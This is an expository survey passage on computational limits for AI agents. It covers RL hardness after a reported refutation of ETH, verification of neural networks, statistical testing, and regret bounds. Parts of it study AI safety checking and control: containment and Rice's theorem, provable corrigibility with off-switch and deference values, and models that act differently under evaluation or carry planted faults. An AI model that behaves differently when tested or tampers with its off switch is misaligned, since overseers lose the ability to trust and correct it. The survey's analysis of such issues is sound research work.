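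The agent knows the features φ and has to learn the weights θ. If the best attainable values have exactly this form and there are only a few actions, the number of samples it needs is polynomial in d, however many states there are. But Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good policy in all such environments unless NP = RP. This holds even if there are only three actions and no chance in how the state changes. Their proof turns a formula into an environment:

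1. Take a 3-SAT formula with at most one solution. Each state consists of an assignment of truth values and the number of steps taken so far.
2. In each state the agent gets a condition that the assignment violates, and chooses which of its three variables to flip. The solution satisfies this condition, so at least one of the three variables has the wrong value. Flipping that one brings the agent a step closer.
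3. The agent receives a reward when it reaches the solution, with a probability that falls with the number of steps. After l steps, with k variables still wrong, the best attainable value is (1 − (l + k)/N)^r, where the proof chooses the constants N and r.
4. If we write true as 1 and false as −1, then k is a linear function of the assignment. The value is therefore a weighted sum of products of at most r variables. These products are the features, and the weights encode the solution.

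With 100 variables and r = 2, there are only 5,051 features for 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. An agent that runs out of time may also receive a reward, but the proof makes this too unlikely for a polynomial-time agent to notice. A program that doesn't know the solution can therefore simulate the environment by giving no reward until the agent finds the solution. If the agent learned to do well, the program would have solved the formula.

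The sample guarantee still holds in these environments, but no feasible agent can meet it unless NP = RP. The refutation of ETH does not affect this result.

### Bounds that lost their premise

A second theorem by Kane and colleagues used randomised ETH to show that learning takes at least roughly d^(log d) time, which is more than polynomial. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) used the same assumption to prove that the time grows exponentially with a fixed power of d. The 2026 refutation removes the premise of both proofs. It also removes the premise of the proof by Golowich and colleagues that their quasipolynomial planning algorithm for observable POMDPs is close to the best possible, and of the argument that efficient inference in Bayesian networks requires small treewidth.

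The 2026 refutation does not affect results that assume only P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE, or those that need no unproved assumption, such as the incomputability of AIXI and the EXP-hardness of planning from compressed descriptions. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations underline the importance of unconditional lower bounds, but adds that such bounds are far beyond current techniques for general models of computation.

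A weaker assumption, SH, can restore much of what ETH supported. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put it forward in 1990, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose using it in place of ETH in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. SH is consistent with the new algorithm because the exponent in the algorithm's running time, n log log n / √log n, eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and conditions in total into a problem whose size, or another chosen measure, is N, with N at most about s^b. Brunner and colleagues prove that, under SH, no algorithm solves the problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps. If the reduction squares the size, for example, b is 2 and the theorem rules out 2^(N^0.49) steps.

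The last column of the next table is an unpublished derivation from this theorem, which Brunner and colleagues do not apply to agents. The derivation ignores constants and logarithmic factors. For the two learning problems, it uses their extension of the theorem to SH for randomised algorithms.

| Problem | Lower bound on time from ETH | Lower bound on time from SH |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in an observable POMDP of size L | L^(log L) | L^((log L)^(1−ε)) |
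| Learning with d linear features, second theorem of 2022 | d^(log d) | d^((log d)^(1−ε)) |
| Learning with d linear features, theorem of 2023 | 2^(d^c) for a fixed c | 2^(d^(c−ε)) |
| Inference in a network of treewidth w | Little better than the treewidth method | None by this route |

To derive the L^(log L) lower bound from ETH, a proof has to turn a formula with n variables into an environment of size L ≈ 2^√n. If 3-SAT needs 2^(n^0.99) steps, planning needs about L^((log L)^0.98). For L = 2¹⁰⁰, this is L⁹¹ instead of L¹⁰⁰. A polynomial-time planner would solve 3-SAT in 2^O(√n) steps, so even assuming that 3-SAT needs 2^(n^0.51) steps would rule out such a planner. The same argument applies to the second theorem of 2022, provided that reducing the formula to at most one solution enlarges it only slightly.

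The 2023 theorem starts from a version of 3-SAT in which every assignment to an unsolvable formula violates at least a fixed share of the conditions. Brunner and colleagues show that this version remains hard under SH, because translating ordinary 3-SAT into it enlarges the formula only by logarithmic factors.

The treewidth argument is different because it keeps w fixed while the formula grows. An inference algorithm that substantially beat the treewidth method would solve 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, with c as small as we like for large enough w. ETH ruled out such running times, but the new algorithm achieves them, so there is no longer a contradiction. The limit on inference may still hold, but it needs another proof.

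SH may fail too, since it also lacks the kind of support that Gasarch describes for P ≠ NP. If someone solved 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.4) steps, the argument against polynomial-time planners for observable POMDPs would fail as well. The main theorem of Kane and colleagues would still hold, because that running time is not polynomial.

### Assumptions about equilibria and encryption

Aviad Rubinstein's 2016 bound for approximate Nash equilibria assumes "ETH for PPAD" rather than ETH itself. This hypothesis concerns End-of-Line, the problem that defines PPAD. Two circuits describe a huge network of paths, and the task is to find the end of a path from a given starting point. ETH for PPAD says that this takes 2^Ω̃(M) steps, where M is the length of the circuits' description and the tilde allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this assumption, no deterministic algorithm can find a sufficiently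 good approximate equilibrium of every m-by-m game in m^((log m)^(1−ξ)) steps, for any fixed ξ between 0 and 1.

*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) and *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026), both from October, still use the hypothesis in this form. The new algorithm does not refute it. A 3-SAT formula with about M variables can express the End-of-Line problem, so the algorithm solves that problem in 2^O(M log log M / √log M) steps. This reduces the exponent by less than a factor of log M, which the tilde in the hypothesis allows. The algorithm might refute a version without the tilde. The same translation into 3-SAT shows that ETH for PPAD implies SH, so Rubinstein's bound rests on a stronger assumption than the restored bounds for POMDPs.

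In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi use a cryptographic assumption to prove that exploring an environment can be harder than the corresponding supervised learning problem, in which the learner predicts outcomes from examples it receives. They assume that learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, each answer shows whether an odd number of the relevant inputs are switched on, some answers are wrong, and the task is to find which inputs are relevant. If every answer were right, solving linear equations would be a fast way to do this, but the errors build up as equations are combined. If 10% of the answers are wrong, an equation that combines 50 of them is right with probability only about 0.500007. The refutation of ETH leaves this assumption intact, because the assumption rules out only algorithms far faster than the one that refuted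 ETH.

An advance in cryptanalysis could still undermine a bound that assumes a cryptographic problem is hard. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms. Every bound of this kind should therefore state exactly which problem it assumes to be hard.

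## Proofs about checking whether an agent is safe

A safe agent may exist even if nobody knows how to build it, and a designer may build one without being able to show that it is safe. For the pump plant, a safe controller exists, since one that never runs a pump cannot flood anything. Building a controller that is both safe and useful is harder. Showing that a given controller will never run a pump against a shut valve is a separate problem, even if the controller is safe. A proof that such checking is hard or impossible therefore doesn't imply that safe agents cannot exist or that nobody can build them.

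### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. For example, no general method can determine whether a program will ever send the command to open a certain valve. The theorem does not cover properties of the code's text, such as whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines, which a computer can easily check.

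In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm. Suppose a program could always determine whether another program will harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. This new program harms people exactly if T halts on I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can contain every superintelligent machine, where containing a machine means stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

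The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is right about every program, but not one that sometimes answers "don't know". A checker is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program, and complete if it certifies every safe one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can be sound, complete and fast, even for finite systems, unless P = PSPACE. Giving up completeness is the least dangerous choice, because the checker then rejects some safe agents, which their designers have to simplify or do without.

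### Agents built to be checkable

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an operating system is correctly implemented.

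Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and argue that the restricted programs engineers can verify, such as those for scheduling trains, are no use against epidemics or poverty. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want to solve don't require that ability.

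Even an agent that can run any program may have provable properties. Suppose a controller can run any program to choose its commands, but a simple interlock blocks every command to run a pump whose valve is shut. The interlock's designers can prove that no such command reaches a pump, whatever the controller computes. A particular safety property can therefore hold even though some of the agent's behavior may be unpredictable. This is also a reply to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

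*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building agents only from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, each layer of an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers always halts. If the network's input has L bits, a checker can in principle try all 2^L inputs, which makes safety decidable. But even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, or about 10²³⁶, which is too many to check.

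Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output instead of the whole agent. A judge program examines every output before release and replaces any that it rejects with a safe default. This works for any agent that halts, and requires one run of the judge per action. The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. A judge that checks whether valves are shut takes one line of code, but a judge that checks for harmful advice would have to predict what people will do with the advice.

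Proofs about particular systems are becoming more common. The Lean proofs of October 2026 about the new 3-SAT algorithms establish what those algorithms do on every input, although no program could do this for all algorithms. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies Lean to software built around large language models. One of its certificates covers an agent's actions, and another limits how much a small edit to a text can change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. The theorem behind the embedding certificate is verified, but it applies only when its premise holds. The premise held for 98–100% of long paragraphs but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries, so the theorem can fail to apply to the very inputs an attacker would choose.

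### Verifying neural networks

Most neural network verifiers work on ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or 0, whichever is larger. The verifier receives a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output. It must prove that the condition holds throughout the range or find an input that violates it. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding a violation is NP-complete. Proving that there is none is coNP-complete, so a single bad input refutes the claim that the condition always holds, but there may be no short proof of that claim when it is true.

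For example, a verifier might have to prove that a small network's output never exceeds 0.6. The network takes an input x between 0 and 1. Its two neurons compute max(0, x − 0.5) and max(0, 0.5 − x), and its output is their sum.

1. The verifier bounds each neuron separately. Each is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 1. This is true but too weak.
2. It splits the range at x = 0.5. Above this point the second neuron is 0, so the output is at most 0.5. Below it the first neuron is 0, and the output is again at most 0.5.

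If x could only lie between 0 and 0.4, the first neuron would always be 0 and the verifier would not need to split into cases. Thirty neurons that can be on or off may require a billion cases. Whether a verifier can handle a network therefore depends on how many neurons remain undecided over the input range, as well as on the network's size. Katz and colleagues used their solver to prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, even though such networks have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Current tools such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN also give complete answers, but people often use them to prove that no small change to a given image will alter its label, which is far narrower than proving that an agent is safe.

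Restricting a network's architecture makes verification tractable only in extreme cases. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) shows that verification takes polynomial time if each layer has a single neuron. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification is already coNP-complete with four neurons per layer.

An agent runs its network again and again, which makes verification harder. *Iterated Narrow Networks* considers a network that repeatedly processes its own output. Estimating its worst output to within a fixed error is NP-hard if the number of steps is at most polynomial in the problem's size, NEXP-hard if the number can be exponentially large, and undecidable if there is no limit. A designer can avoid the harder cases by making a controller clear its memory every 100 steps. The proof then need only cover 100 steps, as long as it allows for every state that the system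 it controls may be in at a reset.

Language models use a different architecture, the transformer. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a 2026 proof that verifying even simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory.

### What testing can establish

Testing does not require access to an agent's code. If an agent fails in a fraction p of cases, it passes all of n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of 10⁻⁹ requires about 3 billion.

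Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that society will demand a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from high-impact systems. At that rate, an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second would still fail about once every 11.6 days. A test of 3 billion trials would take only 35 days at this speed, so the number of trials alone doesn't prevent testing when decisions are quick and inexpensive to test. If each trial is a day's work in a real plant, the same test needs over 8 million years of operation, divided among the available plants.

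The other conditions are often harder to meet. The trials must be independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the agent will meet in use. If a rare phrase triggers a failure, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for it. Models may also behave differently when tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, some deliberately planted faults are undetectable by any efficient test.

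*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests. It says the 0.1% of cases where a system fails are more informative than its 99.9% score. Testers who search for failures find them sooner, but if they find none, the 3/n rule does not apply because their trials do not represent normal use.

Proofs can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers prove that a controller can fail only during a power cut, and that a power cut affects one decision in a million. They can then show that the overall failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ by showing that the controller fails in fewer than one in 1,000 decisions during power cuts. About 3,000 trials without a failure under realistic power cuts are enough.

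### Provable corrigibility

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, proved that a safety layer can make a utility-maximising agent corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes", which contain no force strong enough to break the layer. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and gives the agent five values in order of priority:

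1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty of up to 1 for changing what it would be possible to achieve later.
5. Usefulness: the ordinary task reward, between −B and B.

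The agent maximises a weighted sum of these values. Suppose B is 1, the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, and the weights are 10, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Acting without approval loses 20 points on deference and gains at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, so waiting always scores at least 7 points higher. By the same reasoning, telling the truth scores at least 3 points higher than lying, and avoiding impact at least 1 point higher than causing it. An agent that maximises this sum in a single round therefore always waits, tells the truth and avoids impact.

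Nayebi also bounds the effect of errors. If the agent's learned utility is never wrong by more than ε₁ and its policy comes within ε₂ of the best possible value, then with these weights the probability of a safety failure is at most (1/7 + 1/3 + 1)·(ε₂ + 4ε₁). That is about 0.7% when ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.001. The abstract describes ε₁ as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be at most ε₁ in every possible history. A low average error on test data does not establish this, so someone still has to verify that the learned utility stays within the bound.

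Corrigibility does not make an agent beneficial. In Nayebi's example, an action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent asks for permission, gets it, and takes the harmful action.

The guarantee weakens rapidly over several rounds. For T rounds with discount factor γ, the error bound contains the factor

1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1)

This factor appears because discounting makes late rounds count less toward a policy's total error, so a policy can be close to optimal overall and still fail often near the end. For γ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, the factor is about 340,000.

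The proof also requires each safety margin (7, 3 and 1 in the example) to exceed 2Rγ/(1 − γ), where R is the largest possible reward per round. Because the weights are in descending order, R is more than four times the weight on low impact, and the margin for low impact is smaller than that weight. γ must therefore be below 1/9, which is stricter than the upper limit of 1/3 that Nayebi states. With γ below 1/9, the error factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to allow larger values of γ, but does not work out the resulting margins.

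The multi-round theorem also covers loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If no safety failure occurs, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of loss of control exceeding 0.9 within 100 rounds is at most 99.6%. The guarantee against safety failures would hold in full for an agent with no errors, but it is useful for a bounded agent only if its errors are extremely small or it acts for very few rounds.

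Nayebi then considers agents that an attacker may have modified. No program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility, which Nayebi proves by another reduction from the halting problem. Nayebi extends this result to checkers that use oversight protocols such as debate.

If the checker considers only a limited number of steps, the problem becomes decidable, and Nayebi claims to have a fast randomised test for it. An agent counts as safe only if its probability of failing within those steps is exactly zero. But the test runs many simulations and accepts the agent if the estimated failure rate is below 1/4, so an agent that fails 10% of the time would almost always pass.

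No fast test can decide whether an agent's failure probability is exactly zero unless NP = RP. Consider an agent that guesses a random assignment for a 3-SAT formula and misbehaves if the assignment satisfies it. Its failure probability is zero exactly when the formula has no solution, so such a test would also solve 3-SAT. A checker with limited time can still run the agent repeatedly. If n independent runs show no failure, the checker can conclude with about 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/n.

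### From worst-case theorems to general conclusions

Yao claims that aligning machine-learning systems is logically impossible, and offers several theorems in support. One is that verifying a policy is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula with m variables into a policy that acts unsafely on exactly the inputs that make the formula false. If there is only one such input, the policy's error rate is 2⁻ᵐ, so the proof works only for error tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ.

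This intractable range shrinks as m grows, contrary to Yao's assertion that a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ falls within it for any sufficiently complex system. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ is below 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer can then try every input, since there are at most 2²⁹, or about 537 million. For larger m, the proof doesn't apply at this tolerance, and about 3 billion random inputs are enough to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a policy that never fails from one that fails on more than 10⁻⁹ of inputs.

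Another of Yao's theorems states that the safe weight settings of a ReLU network have measure zero, so a randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being safe. A network with one neuron is a counterexample. Suppose its output is max(0, wx + b) for inputs x between 0 and 1, and any output above 10 is unsafe. Whenever w and b are both between 0 and 1, the output is at most 2, so the safe settings include a square of area 1. The proof assumes that a tiny change in the weights can always make a safe network unsafe, but this fails if the network's outputs stay well below the unsafe limit. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

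Yao also calculates that if only one behavior is safe, safe policies are a vanishing fraction of all policies. This doesn't show that safe policies are hard to find, because programs that multiply correctly are also a vanishing fraction of all programs, and people write them without searching at random.

Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a capable AI will seek out edge cases. This is a good reason to require that an agent be safe on every input. But the hardness theorems are about a checker that must handle every agent, and a designer needs a proof for only one agent. The theorems would matter more if training favoured agents that are hard to check. Even then, a sound checker would return "don't know" more often but would not certify an unsafe agent.

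Großmann's argument is more careful. It cites Yao, Alfonseca and colleagues, and Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026), which argues that certifying alignment over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. The results support the conclusion that no general procedure can certify every system, but not Großmann's stronger heading, "Alignment is not solvable". Großmann also notes that model checking, which tests whether a system obeys rules such as "a shutdown follows every alarm", is PSPACE-complete for a standard language of such rules. Engineers have still used it successfully on hardware and software for decades.

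Two of Großmann's other objections do not depend on worst-case complexity. One is that rare failures add up over many decisions, which makes strong guarantees more necessary but does not show that they are impossible.

The other objection concerns Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. Großmann argues that its guarantees depend on the model and the specification, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption. For example, a proof that a controller never floods a plant does not cover flooding from a pipe missing from the model.

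## Regret bounds and the computing time they need

Regret bounds compare an agent's total loss with that of the best strategy in a fixed set. They don't rely on a model of the environment, so a wrong model can't invalidate them, and many hold for every possible sequence of losses. Most also come with an explicit algorithm, so we can work out how much computing time an agent needs to achieve the guarantee.

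### The Hedge algorithm

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm, a form of multiplicative weights, chooses repeatedly among N options, which theorists call experts. An expert can be a supplier, a forecasting method or a complete policy. Every loss lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives these steps:

1. Give each expert a weight of 1.
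2. In each round, pick an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and do what it recommends.
3. Observe the loss ℓ of every expert, whether or not it was the one picked, and multiply that expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where η is a fixed learning rate.

Suppose the operator who buys one spare part a day from either of two suppliers for 100 days can also inspect the other supplier's part. With η = 0.24, each faulty part lowers its supplier's weight by 21%. If only the first supplier's part is faulty on the first day, the operator picks that supplier with probability 0.44 on the second day.

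The proof of Hedge's bound tracks the total weight W of all experts, which starts at N:

1. If Hedge's expected loss in a round is h, W shrinks to at most e^(−ηh + η²/8) times its previous value. After T rounds with a total expected loss of H, W is at most N·e^(−ηH + η²T/8).
2. The best expert, with a total loss of L, still has a weight of e^(−ηL), so W is at least that large.
3. Comparing the two limits and taking logarithms gives H − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

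The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

Expected regret ≤ √((T/2) ln N)

For two suppliers and 100 days, the bound is 5.9 faults. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits the bound to Freund and Schapire. A better proof could not lower it, because Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, construct losses that force this much regret on the algorithm. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no other algorithm can improve on the growth rate √(T ln N) in the worst case. An agent that does not know T in advance can lower η over time, which raises the bound by only a constant factor.

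The proof makes no assumptions about where the losses come from. An adversary may choose them after seeing the weights, as long as it does not see the random pick. The guarantee would fail without randomness. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, point out that an adversary can make any deterministic agent lose 1 in every round by giving a loss only to the expert the agent is about to pick. After T rounds the agent has lost T, while the best of the N experts has lost at most T/N.

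Hedge's update resembles Bayes' rule, with e^(−ηℓ) in place of the likelihood, and the survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes that the starting weights can serve as a prior. But this prior does not have to be true. Unlike the convergence proofs for Bayesian agents, Hedge's bound holds even if every expert is always wrong.

### Many experts and limited time

Over a million rounds with N = 2²⁰ experts (about a million), the regret is at most about 2,600, an average of 0.0026 per round. With N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the number of ways to set 1,000 on/off switches, it is at most about 18,600, an average of 0.019 per round. The bound grows slowly with N because it depends on the logarithm of N.

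Hedge's computation grows in proportion to the number of experts, N. With 2²⁰ experts, it makes about 10¹² weight updates in total, which takes less than 20 minutes at a billion a second. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ experts, it would have to store about 10³⁰¹ weights, which is infeasible even though the extra experts raise the regret bound only a little.

Structure can remove this price. Suppose a network operator sends a message through 1,000 stages in every round, with a choice of two links at each stage. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ routes but only 2,000 links, and a route's delay is the sum of the delays on its links. Kalai and Vempala's method, follow the perturbed leader, works as follows:

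1. Add up the delay on each link over all past rounds.
2. Add a fresh random number to each total.
3. Take the route that is shortest according to these adjusted totals.

The random numbers make the agent's choices unpredictable. Suppose two experts have losses of 0 and ½ in the first round, 1 and 0 in the second, 0 and 1 in the third, and keep alternating between 1 and 0 after that. An agent that always follows the expert with the lowest total loss so far loses 1 in every round after the first, while each expert loses only about half as much in total.

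Kalai and Vempala prove that the expected regret over T rounds is at most 2√(DRAT), where D is the largest total difference between two decisions, R is the largest loss in a round, and A is the largest sum of the losses on all links in a round. If each link's delay is at most 0.001, so that no route's delay exceeds 1, then D = 2,000, R = 1 and A = 2. Over a million rounds the regret is at most about 126,000, or 12.6% of the largest possible loss per round. Hedge's bound is 1.9%, and this method needs 46 times as many rounds to match it, but each round takes only a few thousand operations. A lazy version has the same expected loss and recalculates the route in only about 63,000 of the million rounds, although its guarantee does not cover adversaries that react to the agent's choices.

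For routes, Takimoto and Warmuth had already found a way to run a version of Hedge without listing every path. Kalai and Vempala's method has the advantage of working for any problem where the losses add up over a small number of parts and the best decision in hindsight is feasible to find. Many planning problems fail the second condition because they are NP-hard even when the agent knows all the losses. Kakade and colleagues showed in 2009 how to use an approximate optimiser instead, provided the losses add up in this way.

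In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) give the agent an oracle that returns the best expert for any mixture of past losses in a single step, but they assume nothing about how the experts' losses are related. With N experts, the agent can bring its average regret below ε in total time of about √N/ε², compared with N/ε² for Hedge. Hazan and Koren also prove that no algorithm with this oracle can do better than √N, apart from logarithmic factors. For 2²⁰ experts, √N is 1,024, but for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ it is about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰.

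With the same oracle, an agent that learns from random examples needs only about log N steps. The expert that did best on past random examples will probably do well on new ones, but an adversary can choose examples on which it does badly. Problems with weaker adversaries are between these two in difficulty. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for when situations are random and an adversary chooses only the losses. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) also lets the adversary influence the situations, provided it cannot concentrate on a few rare ones.

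If there are infinitely many experts, the Littlestone dimension d replaces ln N in the bound. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when one of the experts is always right. The classic learner that achieves the optimal regret has to calculate this dimension repeatedly. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026) cites proofs that this is intractable even for finite sets of experts, and that for some infinite sets no program can run the learner. The paper's algorithm uses an oracle that reports whether any expert fits a given set of data. It makes about T^(v+1) calls, where v is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the experts can label in every possible way. Earlier methods needed T raised to a power exponential in d. Even with v = 1, a million rounds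 take about 10¹² calls.

Attias and colleagues also show that an agent cannot make far fewer such calls without risking higher regret. If it makes Q calls over T rounds, with Q well below √T, its regret can be of order T/Q, even if the oracle returns the best expert. With 100 calls in a million rounds, that is about 10,000.

### Swap regret

External regret, the measure used so far, compares the agent with one that follows a single expert throughout. An agent can have no external regret and still make a systematic mistake. Suppose an operator buys from supplier A on 50 days and from supplier B on another 50. The table shows how many faulty parts each supplier would have delivered.

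| Supplier | On the 50 days when the operator chose A | On the 50 days when the operator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 40 | 45 |

The operator received 20 + 10 = 30 faulty parts, fewer than any single supplier would have delivered. But buying from C whenever it chose A would have reduced this to 15. Swap regret measures such missed improvements:

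Swap regret = Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)·ℓₜ(i) − min over φ of Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)·ℓₜ(φ(i))

Here pₜ(i) is the probability of action i in round t, and φ assigns each action a replacement. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that an agent with low swap regret also has low external regret, because φ may replace every action with the same one.

There are Nᴺ possible functions φ, so treating each as an expert requires Nᴺ weights and replaces ln N in Hedge's bound with N ln N. In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour achieved the same rate with a feasible amount of computation. Their agent runs a separate copy of a learner such as Hedge for each action and combines the copies' recommendations by solving a system of linear equations. It needs about N ln N/ε² rounds to bring average swap regret below ε, and about N³ steps in total for a fixed ε.

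In 2023, two groups independently found a much faster method for large N. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues call their version TreeSwap (*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*). It runs learners on d time scales. The slowest makes M updates over the whole run. The next restarts after each of these updates and makes M updates before the next restart, and so on. The agent plays the average of their recommendations. If a learner needs M rounds to reach an external regret of ε, the agent has a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d after Mᵈ rounds. Peng and Rubinstein give nearly the same algorithm in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*. With Hedge as the learner, the method takes (ln N/ε²)^O(1/ε) rounds of about N steps each.

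The better method depends on N. The next table gives the number of rounds for an average swap regret of 0.2, using Hedge's bound with ε = 0.1 and d = 10 for TreeSwap.

| Number of actions | Blum and Mansour's method | TreeSwap |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁰ | 2 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 9 × 10³⁰⁴ | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |

With a million actions the older method is far better, and with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ neither is usable. Both 2023 papers prove that, in the worst case, the number of rounds must grow either nearly in proportion to N or exponentially in some power of 1/ε. The faster method's guarantee also covers only swap regret computed from the agent's probabilities. If swap regret is computed from the actions the agent draws, and the adversary can react to them, about N rounds are necessary.

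Structured actions help with external regret but do not generally help with swap regret. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) constructs a setting where each action consists of d yes-or-no choices and every learner's average swap regret stays above about 1/(log T)⁶ until T is exponential in a power of d. An exception is when the action is a single number and the losses are convex, where *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) achieves a total swap regret of about √T.

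### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. Calibration helps anyone who acts on the forecasts. For example, a controller that earns 10 by running a sound pump and loses 20 by running a worn one should run the pump if the probability of wear is below one third. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% probability of wear, running the pump earns 10 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 4 on average. But calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If pumps are worn a quarter of the time, a forecaster that always gives 25% is calibrated, even though its forecasts don't distinguish worn pumps from sound ones.

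No deterministic forecaster can guarantee calibration, because an adversary can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can achieve calibration against any sequence. Over T rounds, this forecaster's total error, the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual number of events for each forecast value, grows like T^(2/3). In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson lowered the exponent to 0.663 in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*. Ignoring constants, this reduces the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500. No forecaster can get the exponent below 0.543.

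Dai and Fishelson's proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but does not provide an efficient one. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) describes a polynomial-time forecaster with an exponent below 2/3, though the paper does not state how far below.

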